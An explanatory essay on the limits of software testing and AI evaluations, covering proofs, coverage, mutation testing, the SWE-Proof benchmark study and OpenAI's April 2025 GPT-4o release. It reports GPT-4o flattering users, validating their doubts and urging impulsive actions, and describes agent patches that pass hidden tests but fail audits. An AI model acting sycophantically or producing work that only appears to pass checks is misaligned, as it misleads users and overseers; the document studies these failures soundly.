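# What automated tests and AI evaluations can and cannot show

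## What a test result says, and what it leaves unmeasured

An automated test is code that runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. Programmers collect these tests into a test suite, which is usually run in full after every change. Developers of AI systems use evaluations for the same purpose. An evaluation is a set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the system's responses. Both methods observe a system in a limited number of cases. The standard definition of testing, in *Chapter 4* of the software engineering reference guide SWEBOK, includes this limit. It defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on "a finite set of test cases" chosen from a usually infinite range of possible runs. Software engineers have argued for more than half a century about what passing every test shows about the runs that weren't tested.

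### One test of one function

A test consists of an input, an execution and a verdict. Take a small function, written in the language Python, that returns the mean of a list of numbers:

```
def mean(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

One test of the function mean checks that mean([2, 4]) returns 3. The input is the list [2, 4], the execution is one call to the function, and the verdict comes from comparing the returned value with 3. Engineers use the word "oracle" for whatever determines whether an output is right. Here the oracle is the expected value, 3, which someone worked out by hand. In other tests it may be a rule, a person or another model.

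When this test passes, it shows that this version of the function returned 3 for this list. That rules out some wrong programs, such as one that adds up the numbers without dividing. But a wrong function would still pass if it always returned 3, returned the median, or averaged only the smallest and largest entries. Adding the test mean([1, 2, 9]) = 4 would catch all three, but not a function that goes wrong only on lists of more than a thousand entries.

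The function as written has problems that the first test does not check for. It divides by zero and crashes on an empty list. If a list contains 10³⁰⁸ twice, the running total exceeds the largest number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic can hold, and the function returns infinity, even though the true mean, 10³⁰⁸, can be stored. Nobody timed the call, and timing it on a list of two entries would have revealed very little about the function's speed.

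Engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. A fault is a defect in a program, whether or not it has ever caused wrong behaviour. A failure is an occasion on which the system behaves wrongly. The averaging code always lacks a case for the empty list, but a failure occurs only if, for example, a shop's reporting software uses it to compute the average order on a day without orders. Whether the omission is a fault depends on the specification, which states what a program must do for all the inputs it covers. If the specification requires an answer only for non-empty lists, the mistake lies with whoever passed in an empty one.

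A test can run a faulty line and still pass. *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) summarises a model by Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt with four conditions for exposing a fault: the test must reach the fault, the fault must put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state must spread to the final result, and the tester must be able to see the wrong part of that result. Suppose a programmer writing a mean function in Python types //, the whole-number division sign, instead of /. The test mean([2, 4]) runs the faulty line and passes, because 6 divides evenly by 2. The list [2, 3] produces 2 instead of 2.5, but if the program rounds averages down before printing them, the user sees 2 either way.

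### Evaluations and sampled answers

An AI evaluation has the same basic structure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. A task is a single test with its success criteria, a trial is one attempt at the task, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt.

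Evaluations use multiple trials because a language model usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. One pass is therefore weak evidence even about that prompt. By contrast, running mean([2, 4]) a thousand more times would add almost nothing. A model's score can also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Anthropic gives the example of an agent (a model that acts over many steps, using tools) that succeeds in 75% of its trials on a task. Over three trials, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and a report could give either figure as its score.

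### Four states of a property

Someone might want a system never to crash, to answer within a second, or not to flatter its users. Given the available evidence, any such property is in one of four states.

A claim about a program can sometimes be proved for all cases. In exact arithmetic, a few lines of algebra show that the mean of any non-empty list lies between its smallest and largest entries. Exhaustive testing can also prove a claim when there are few possible inputs. Cem Kaner, in *The Impossibility of Complete Testing*, describes a program that adds a number from 1 to 100 to a number from 1 to 25. A machine can try all 2,500 valid pairs.

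Test results may support a claim about a system up to a stated failure rate, which is the probability that the system fails on one use drawn from a stated range of uses. If someone runs `mean` on 3,000 lists drawn at random from real use, checks each answer and finds no error, the failure rate in that use is probably below one in a thousand. A later section explains the calculation.

A single failing case is enough to disprove a general claim about a program. mean([]) crashes, so the claim that this version of the function "never crashes on a list" is false, however many other lists work. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

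Or nobody has measured it, which is where the speed of mean stands.

A report of "no failures found" is true after 3,000 careful checks and equally true after none, so it can describe either a supported claim or an unmeasured one. To tell which, the reader needs to know how many trials there were, how the testers chose them, and what the grader could detect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a more specific claim. Before testing, the researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recorded their hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of about 0.003%. Under that hypothesis, rarer new kinds remain possible.

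### How a property goes unmeasured

The most familiar way for tests to miss a failure is never to reach the condition that causes it. Kaner borrows an example from the testing author Glen Myers, a program with a single loop and five decision points. It has about 100 trillion distinct paths, and at five minutes per test a tester would need a billion years to cover them. Kaner also describes a real case, in office telephone software he helped to write. A phone could keep ten calls on hold, and the programmers had reserved memory for twenty, to be safe. If a caller hung up while on hold, the software failed to release that call's slot, though it cleared all the slots whenever the phone fell idle. The phone crashed only if eleven callers hung up while on hold and the user then put ten more on hold, without the phone falling idle at any point. Nobody tested that sequence, and it crashed the phones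 of stockbrokers at a trial site on their busiest days.

The same bug shows how a test can reach a condition without anyone checking the result. Any tester who put one call on hold and let the caller hang up ran the faulty code. The call vanished from the display, as it should. A few instructions later the phone went idle and wiped the leftover slot, so only someone inspecting the memory at that instant could have noticed the error. A test that calls mean([2, 3]) and checks only that the program did not crash has the same weakness, and would pass even with the wrong division sign.

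In other cases the tester checks a substitute for the result that matters. An agent that books flights may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the customer needs a reservation in the airline's database, so Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. A grader that reads only the closing message can't tell whether the reservation exists. The tester can easily fix this by querying the database. For something like usefulness, there is no such record, and the tester may only be able to check a substitute.

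Finally, the tester may check the right thing too few times. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt on 1% of runs, ten trials will show no harmful answer about 90% of the time. Larger samples catch rarer failures but can still miss some. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model, and gives its limit as behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a test of a million. ChatGPT has so many users that even a low rate can affect many people. OpenAI sampled conversations after a release in August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) puts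 that at 560,000 people.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Several of these gaps appeared in one product update. In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 24 and 25 the company rolled out a new version that turned out to be markedly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account of the review that let the update through, reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

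The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the company ran the candidate through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The company also ran safety evaluations, which focused on harm by malicious users, and an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those results also looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

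OpenAI had many good test results when it considered the launch, but no evaluation in its release process measured sycophancy. The company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its launch checks. The A/B test had almost certainly produced sycophantic replies in conversations with real users, but OpenAI measured approval and return visits, both of which flattery can increase.

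OpenAI reports that some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model at length before launch, said it "felt" slightly off, but that their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In the newspaper account, however, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected to over-the-top validation of users, and three employees describe an internal channel set up specifically to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, people at OpenAI had identified the problem, but the company had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable test results.

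OpenAI launched the model and later said that was the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was going with the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the human testers. That seems right for this release, but whether companies should generally side with the testers is harder to judge, because neither OpenAI nor the journalists report how often testers had felt uneasy about a model that then caused no trouble.

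Users complained at once. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this version, from late March, was sycophantic too; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst of the behaviour, but the restored model had never passed a sycophancy evaluation either.

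OpenAI then promised to add such evaluations to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. It published results in August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline sycophancy evaluation where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live figures are preliminary, but they are better evidence because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which pushed the model towards doing well on measures like the offline evaluation. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that emotional dependency remains hard to measure, partly because it appears to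 be rare.

Engineers and researchers hold five main views on how to deal with what a test suite or an evaluation has not shown: only proof can cover the untested cases; one can measure how thorough a suite is; a run of tests without failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate; the failures already seen predict the unseen ones; and software must also be monitored in use.

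## The view that only proof can cover the untested cases

Some computer scientists hold that testing can never establish that a program is correct, because almost all of its possible runs stay untested however long testing continues. They argue that only reasoning about the program's text can cover the rest. The best-known statement of this view is Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, though people quote the argument behind it much less often.

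### Dijkstra's argument

Dijkstra (1970) included the remark in *Notes on Structured Programming*, as the corollary of a section on reliability. He had dated the text August 1969, although later writers often date the remark to 1972. In October 1969 he made the same point at a software engineering conference in Rome, where the NATO (1969) report quotes him as saying, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." He spoke just after the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who had argued that a number of test cases would be enough if the tester picked the right ones.

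Dijkstra's argument starts with a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny share of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, feeding in numbers and checking the results, can try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that anyone who wants to show convincingly that a mechanism is correct has to examine its internal structure.

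His figure is out of date. A modern processor core that performs a billion multiplications a second could multiply all 2⁵⁴ pairs in about seven months, and a thousand cores could do it in about five hours. But modern processors multiply 64-bit numbers, which makes 2¹²⁸ pairs, and testing them all at a trillion pairs a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

Large programs make the problem worse. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of about pᴺ. For 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%. This calculation is simplified because it treats faults in different components as independent, but it shows why Dijkstra wanted far more confidence in each part than sampling could give him.

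One of his own proofs concerns a program that finds the remainder when a is divided by d, using only doubling, halving and subtraction. In Python it looks like this:

```
r, dd = a, d
while dd <= r:
    dd = 2 * dd
while dd != d:
    dd = dd // 2
    if dd <= r:
        r = r - dd
```

Here a and d are whole numbers, with a at least 0 and d greater than 0. For a = 17 and d = 5, the program doubles dd from 5 to 10 to 20. It then halves dd twice, subtracting 10 and then 5 from 17, which leaves 2 in r.

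The proof relies on two facts about the variables. The first is that r is less than dd when the doubling stops and after every pass through the halving loop. Halving dd leaves r less than twice dd, and if r is still at least dd, the program subtracts dd once, which brings r below it. The second is that r always differs from a by a multiple of d, because the program changes r only by subtracting dd, which is always d times a power of two. When the program stops, dd is back at d, so r lies between 0 and d − 1 and is therefore the remainder. The argument doesn't depend on the values 17 and 5, so it holds for every permitted a and d, including numbers nobody has tried.

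Dijkstra admitted that the length of a similar proof infuriated him, and he did not expect programmers to write one for every loop. He wanted them to build programs from a few simple structures so that the reasoning would stay short.

### Whether the right tests could be enough

Goodenough and Gerhart gave a fuller answer to Perlis's suggestion about the right test cases in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975). They proved that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors if the rule for choosing the tests meets two conditions, which Zhu, Hall and May explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997). The rule must be reliable, meaning that all the test sets it allows give the same verdict, so a program that passes one passes them all. It must also be valid, meaning that for every error in the program, at least one of the allowed test sets reveals it.

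When both conditions hold, passing a single allowed test set is enough to prove that the program has no errors. Suppose the program passes one allowed set but contains an error. Because the rule is reliable, the program passes all the other allowed sets too. But because the rule is valid, the program must fail at least one allowed set, which is a contradiction.

The function `mean` with the wrong division sign, //, shows how each condition can fail. Suppose the rule is "test any one list of two whole numbers". The list [2, 3] exposes the fault, so the rule is valid, but [2, 4] passes, so the rule is not reliable. If the rule is "test any one list of two even numbers", every allowed test passes, so the rule is reliable, but it isn't valid because no allowed test exposes the fault.

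Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that for any given program, a rule for choosing tests is valid, reliable or both. It is valid if some test set it allows exposes a fault, and if none does, every set passes and the rule is reliable. So whether a rule meets both conditions depends on which faults the program contains, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no mechanical procedure can produce, for every program, a finite test set that is sure to reveal an error if there is one. Such a set always exists, since any input is enough for a correct program and one input on which it fails is enough for a faulty one. The difficulty is finding the set without already knowing whether the program is correct.

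The impossibility follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program M, there is a program P that takes a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. If P's specification requires the answer 0 for every n, P is correct exactly when M never stops. If M stops after ten million steps, P passes every test with n below ten million.

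Suppose some procedure could always supply a finite set of tests that catches P whenever P is wrong. Running those tests, each of which takes a limited time, would then show whether M ever stops. Turing showed that no method can determine this for every M, so the procedure can't exist.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) found the same limit in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. They studied a technique that judges test data by whether it distinguishes a program from altered versions of it. A method that always generated good enough data could also be used to decide whether two programs are equivalent, which no procedure can do for most interesting programming languages.

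These results concern methods that must work without special knowledge of the program. Someone who knows enough about it in advance may need very few tests. In *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*, on BLOG@CACM, software engineering researcher Bertrand Meyer gives a quiz about a function that returns 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 for the inputs 0 to 5. Squaring fits these values, but so does −10 + 5x + |2x − 3| + |2x − 7|, which returns 34 for 6, while squaring returns 36. A reader who already knew that the function was quadratic could have identified it from three of the values.

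Martin (1976), in *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, proved more generally that if a program and its correct version both belong to a known finite set of programs, finitely many tests can establish whether they are equivalent. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of the set. Budd and colleagues showed that a single well-chosen input is enough for one very restricted class of LISP programs. But nobody can list all the programs that a web browser or an operating system might turn out to be.

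The extra knowledge can also come from a proof. Tony Hoare suggested in Rome that a programmer should first prove that a program works on all data if it works on certain data, and then test it on those data. This would have given Perlis his short list of test cases, but someone would have had to do the proof first.

### What a finite run can refute

Dijkstra's remark overstates what testing can do in one respect. When a program violates certain kinds of properties, no test can reveal the bug.

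A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the remainder program never returns d or more. A single run that returned 5 for d = 5 would violate this property, whatever the program did afterwards.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the program returns an answer. No finite run can refute such a property by itself. If someone runs the remainder program with d = 0, which Dijkstra ruled out, it doubles zero forever, and a tester watching from outside can't distinguish this from a very long calculation, however long they wait. Someone who looked at the variables could notice that they aren't changing and work out that they never will, but that is reasoning about the inside of the program. Testers usually set a deadline instead. "It answers within one second" is a safety property, which a slow run can refute, but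 it is a different requirement from the original one. A proof can establish the original. If d is above zero, dd must exceed r after finitely many doublings, and the program then halves it the same number of times, so both loops end.

Other properties concern several runs together. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named these hyperproperties, and secrecy is the usual example. Suppose a login page compares a guess with the stored password letter by letter and replies "wrong" at the first mismatch. A single reply after three milliseconds looks harmless. But if a tester sends the same guess to two accounts that differ only in their passwords, and one reply takes longer, the timing depends on the password. An attacker could use it to work out a password one letter at a time. A test suite that judges each run separately will miss this, even if it contains both runs.

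### What a machine-checked proof adds

Proofs can contain mistakes too. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, published in 1879, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a machine-checked proof, a computer program checks every step, so a reader has to trust the checker but not each line of the argument. Someone must first write the specification in a formal language, and the proof then covers every input that the specification allows.

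Researchers who tried this on AI-written code mostly used small, self-contained exercises. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A coding agent, which edits and runs code, receives a report and the project's code and writes a patch. The benchmark scores the patch with tests the agent can't see.

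For each report, SWE-Proof supplies a formal specification, a corrected implementation and a proof that the implementation meets the specification, in each of three verification systems. One of these systems is based directly on Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. In one report, the plotting library Matplotlib was cutting off part of some histograms. The specification requires a frame that contains every point of the plot and has at least one point on each side. Without the second condition, an enormous frame would pass. Ma and colleagues also checked that the original, faulty code fails to verify, and that most small alterations to the corrected code fail as well.

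To measure how much the hidden tests miss, they gave the 500 reports to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 without any specification. Its patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the reports. An AI auditor then searched for new tests that the model's patch failed but the known correct patch passed. After this audit, 58.2% of the reports still counted as solved.

The difference, 26.8%, is a share of all 500 reports, although Ma and colleagues describe it as a share of the patches that had passed. The auditor overturned 134 of the 425 patches that had passed, or 31.5%. Some of the 134 may be acceptable, since a report can leave open what should happen on an unusual input, and the known correct patch is only one way to settle it.

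They then gave the model a correct specification, either in a formal language or in structured English prose. These are the results, all as shares of the 500 reports:

| What the agent received | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a further check | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% | 58.2% | Audit |
| Structured prose specification | 97.8% | 80.0% | Audit |
| Formal specification (mean of three systems) | 95.1% | 94.2% | Proof |

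Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being right. Formal specifications cut the gap from 26.8 points to 0.9, while prose specifications cut it only to 17.8. Prose still helped, raising the share of patches that survived the audit from 58.2% to 80.0%. The comparison is also uneven. An auditor compared the prose patches with the known correct patch, while the formal patches needed a proof, and AI judges checked that each patch matched the code in the proof. The agent with the formal specification could also run the verifier as it worked. An audit can only search for an input that breaks the patch, so a proof is the stricter check, but only for what its specification covers.

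### Where proved programs still fail

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete, or it may assume something false, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. Hillel Wayne, a writer on formal methods, makes this objection in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*.

Wayne's own example contains a mistake of this kind. Its function returns the entry just before x in a list, or the last entry if x comes first. The specification wrongly required x to be first whenever the answer equals the last entry. In the list [a, r, x, r], the right answer is r, which equals the last entry even though x is not first. The verifier rejected correct code, which exposed the mistake. A specification that requires too little produces no such warning, because faulty code can meet it.

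SWE-Proof gives evidence that AI-written specifications often require too little. When the model had to write formal specifications itself, only 56% passed an audit by AI reviewers. By far the most common defect, found in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the behaviour that the report called for.

In another experiment, the agent wrote its own specification, a proof and a patch. It passed no more of the hidden tests than an agent working without a specification or proof. Also requiring a valid proof lowered its pass rate by only 0.1 points on average, whereas the audit in the matching experiment with prose lowered the rate by 27.0 points. Ma and colleagues count this result in favour of formal specifications. More likely, the agent proved its code against specifications too weak to catch the faults, since about half of the specifications failed the audit even where the patch had passed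 the hidden tests.

Some requirements can't be stated formally. Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 tasks from a harder benchmark, and all three verification systems failed on 22 of them. Most of the 22 patches only renamed or moved code, and the others changed things like side effects, which a specification of a function's results can't describe. Chatbot behaviour is much harder to specify. OpenAI could have added a sycophancy evaluation before it released GPT-4o, but nobody could have supplied the formal definition of flattery that a proof would need.

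Proofs also depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. Dijkstra acknowledged that his remainder program needs exact whole-number arithmetic up to twice a. Python provides that, but in Java, ordinary integers stop at about 2.1 billion and then wrap round to negative numbers. With a = 1.5 billion and d = 1, the doubling would take dd past the limit to a negative number and then to zero, where it would stay. The program would never finish, even though the proof contains no mistake.

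Formally verified software can still fail when its proof rests on false assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. By reviewing and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where proved code met unproved code.

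SWE-Proof also has gaps that no proof covers. Each proof is about a version of the code in the verifier's own language, but the patch that runs is ordinary Python. No proof connects the two, so Ma and colleagues compare them on at least 100,000 generated inputs and have AI auditors look for differences. For two of the verification systems, they can't run the verified version, so they test an AI-written translation of it, which they call the weakest link in the guarantee. In 150 of the 500 cases, at least one of the systems also has to assume how some existing function behaves, and the evidence for that assumption again comes from tests.

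### The defenders' reply

Few defenders of proof claim that it makes testing unnecessary. Meyer lists what still needs testing after a successful proof: the compiler, the machine, the proof tools, and whatever the specification leaves out, typically speed and ease of use. Defenders claim that a proof narrows the search for faults, because any fault in a proved program has to lie in the specification or in something the proof assumes, and people can examine those directly. Fonseca's study supports this. The researchers built a testing tool aimed at those assumptions, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

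The older complaint about proof was its cost. Hoare told the Rome conference that proving correctness was laborious and expensive, and perhaps worthwhile only for crucial parts of a program. Peter Lucas, from IBM's laboratory in Vienna, thought that proof could already be worth the expense. A proof had helped his group find an error in the way a compiler allocated memory, which the product's tests had missed. He was convinced that the proof had cost less than the discussions among highly paid staff about whether the mechanism worked. When someone asked how often such obscure errors turned up in practice, Lucas replied that his point was that nobody knew. Even so, in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008), Meyer judged that neither proof nor any other technique was ready to replace testing as the main method.

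By 2026, AI had taken over much of the work of verification. In SWE-Proof, language models wrote the specifications, corrected implementations and proofs for all 500 reports. Checking the result took 6 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the verification system. The drop of only 0.1 points shows that the agents in the experiments could also write proofs about their own code. These were small repairs, though, with the median fix adding four lines and removing two.

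The models that built SWE-Proof could also see the correct patch and the hidden tests, which a programmer with a new problem doesn't have. Without that help, the models can prove what they have specified but often fail to specify enough. A good specification is useful even apart from the proof. It raised the agent's pass rate on the hidden tests from 85.0% to 95.1%, while telling the agent only which functions and files to change raised it to 88.2%. Ma and colleagues call writing complete specifications from informal requests an open problem.

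## The view that a suite's thoroughness can be measured

Most programs have no formal specification and no proof, so programmers have to judge from the tests alone whether they have tested enough. This is hardest when every test passes, because the program may be right or the tests may be too weak to expose its faults. Many engineers rely on two measures that still work in this case. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of some other listed set of items in it, that the test suite executes. The mutation score is the share of deliberately altered versions of the program that the suite detects.

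In *Coverage and Its Discontents*, Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) say that coverage has the great advantage of not needing a failing test, but that almost no experienced tester treats high coverage as a reliable sign of a good suite. The usual, more modest claim is that low coverage shows where tests are missing, because a suite can't catch a fault in code it never runs, and that suites with more coverage should usually catch more faults.

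### Lines, branches and paths

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes of its decisions that the tests produce, so an "if" counts as fully covered only when some test makes it true and another makes it false. This small Python function shows the difference:

```
def reward(points, member):
    rate = 0
    if member:
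        rate = 10
    return points / rate
```

The call reward(50, True) runs every statement and returns 5, but it covers only one of the two branches. A test of the other branch, reward(50, False), would divide by zero and crash.

Path coverage is the share of complete routes through the code that the tests follow. If a function has ten independent "if" statements in a row, two tests can cover all twenty branches, but there are 1,024 paths. Loops multiply the number further, which is why Myers's short program has 100 trillion. Tools that measure path coverage therefore tend to count only loop-free routes within one function.

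None of these measures detects the bug in `mean` from the first section. The function's body is a single line without branches, so the test `mean([2, 4])` gives it full statement, branch and path coverage, but it still crashes on an empty list. Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run, and here the programmer left out the code to handle an empty list.

### The aviation criterion

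The aviation standard DO-178B requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for the most critical software in an aircraft. A decision such as "(A and B) or C" contains three conditions, A, B and C. For each condition, the suite must include two tests that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes. These pairs show that each condition can affect the decision by itself.

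Suppose an aircraft's software should allow reverse thrust if the left wheel (A) and the right wheel (B) are both on the ground, or if the pilot has switched on an override (C). To show the effect of A, B must be true and C false, since otherwise A makes no difference. To show the effect of B, A must be true and C false. To show the effect of C, "A and B" must be false. The first four rows of this table are enough:

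| Left wheel down (A) | Right wheel down (B) | Override on (C) | (A and B) or C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Allow | Allow |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| No | Yes | Yes | Allow | Refuse |

Only A changes between the first and second rows, only B between the first and third, and only C between the third and fourth. Branch coverage would need only two tests, one for each outcome, while testing every combination would take eight. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

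The last column shows the results if the programmer misplaces the brackets. The faulty version gives the right answer in all four tests, and those tests achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. The mistake appears only in the fifth row, where the override is on but the left wheel is in the air. Replacing the fourth row with the fifth would still have met the criterion and would have caught the fault. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, MC/DC is not a reliable rule, because some of the suites it allows expose the fault and others don't.

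### Mutation testing

A line counts as covered even if the test ignores its result. Mutation testing measures whether the tests would fail if the line contained a mistake. A tool makes a copy of the program, called a mutant, with one small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", or deleting a statement. The tool then runs the suite on the mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. Otherwise, the mutant survives. The tool repeats this for many mutants, and the suite's mutation score is the share it kills. Ma and colleagues used the same idea when they altered corrected code to check that their formal specifications would reject it.

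In `mean`, a tool could replace the division sign with +, −, *, // or % (remainder). On the list [2, 4], these mutants return 8, 4, 12, 3 and 0. The right answer is 3, so the test kills every mutant except the one with whole-number division. A programmer who sees this can add a test such as mean([2, 3]) = 2.5, which raises the score to 100%. The function still crashes on an empty list, but the score doesn't reflect this because the tool only changes existing code.

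Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original program. For example, a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the counter equals 10 behaves the same if it is changed to stop at 10 or more. No procedure can recognise all such equivalent mutants, so someone has to inspect the survivors or accept a score that makes the suite look worse than it is.

For a long time, the main obstacle to mutation testing was the amount of computation, since each mutant may need a full run of the suite. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google, which runs 500 million tests a day, made the method practical. Google's tool mutates only lines that a programmer has just changed and that some test already covers. It makes one mutant per line and shows at most seven surviving mutants per file during code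 review. It doesn't compute an overall score. Reviewers can ask for a test that kills a particular mutant, and programmers can mark a mutant as not useful.

Petrović and colleagues analyzed almost 15 million mutants and found that the more often programmers were shown surviving mutants in a file, the more test code they wrote for it and the fewer new mutants survived. Projects had chosen to join, so part of the effect may come from the kind of team that joins, but that less easily explains why test code for the same files grew over time.

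### Artificial faults and real ones

A high mutation score is useful only if tests that catch small artificial faults also catch real ones. Researchers call this assumption the coupling effect. Andrews (2005) gave early support for it, finding that mutants resembled real faults more closely than faults researchers planted by hand did. The hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested whether mutants are a good substitute for real faults, using 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they reconstructed one suite that missed it and another, differing by a single test, that exposed it. If mutants are a good substitute, the suite that exposed the fault should also kill more mutants, and it did for 73% of the faults.

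Coverage explains part of that success. In 222 of the 480 pairs of suites, the new test ran statements that no earlier test had run, so it naturally killed mutants there. In the other 258 pairs, statement coverage stayed the same, and the mutation score rose in 153 of them, or 59%. That 59% is the better estimate of what mutation adds for a programmer who already measures coverage. The rise was also small. The new test killed two more mutants on average, so a real fault may correspond to very few of the thousands of mutants in a program.

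Groce and colleagues objected that this result mainly shows that suites which catch more faults also kill more mutants, while a tester needs to know whether suites that kill more mutants also catch more faults. Just and colleagues had some evidence that they do. Across about 35,000 automatically generated suites, the mutation score correlated with the detection of real faults more strongly than statement coverage did.

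Google's data bear more directly on whether mutation testing would have helped before the bug got in. Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's programmers had fixed and generated mutants in the lines that each fix changed. They counted a bug as coupled if at least one mutant survived the old tests but died when they added the tests that came with the fix. Of the 1,502 bugs, 1,043 (about 70%) were coupled. Existing tests already covered the code, so measuring coverage would not have revealed the problem.

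The 70% figure is probably higher than a working programmer could expect. The researchers knew which lines to mutate because they had the fix, and they generated every possible mutant in those lines, whereas Google's tool generates only one per line. Generating every mutant may have made little difference, since most mutants in a line were either killed together or survived together. But a programmer would also have had to respond to the right mutant by writing a test that caught the bug.

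Both studies found faults that don't resemble any ordinary mutation. Just and colleagues put 17% of their faults in this group. At Google, researchers inspected 50 uncoupled bugs and found 23 of this kind, which suggests that such bugs made up about 14% of all the bugs in the study. Some were in settings, and others were in the higher-level design. Petrović and colleagues explain that mutation testing can help show whether a programmer has implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it was the right algorithm.

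Other faults escaped only because the tools lacked a suitable alteration. One, in a mathematics library, was the same mistake as in the faulty `mean`, where the code divided whole numbers but needed a fraction. Java uses the same sign for both kinds of division, so swapping signs doesn't produce that mistake. Better tools could include the missing alterations. However, both samples contain only faults that people had already found and fixed, and nobody knows how closely mutants resemble undiscovered faults.

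### Whether more coverage means more faults caught

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made the best-known criticism of coverage in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They suspected that suites with high coverage catch more faults only because they contain more tests. They studied five large Java programs: a library for Microsoft documents, a JavaScript compiler, a database, a charting library and a date library. From each program's own tests, they drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tests, leaving out the sizes for which a program had too few. They drew 1,000 suites of each size per program, 31,000 in all, and compared each suite's coverage with the number of mutants it killed.

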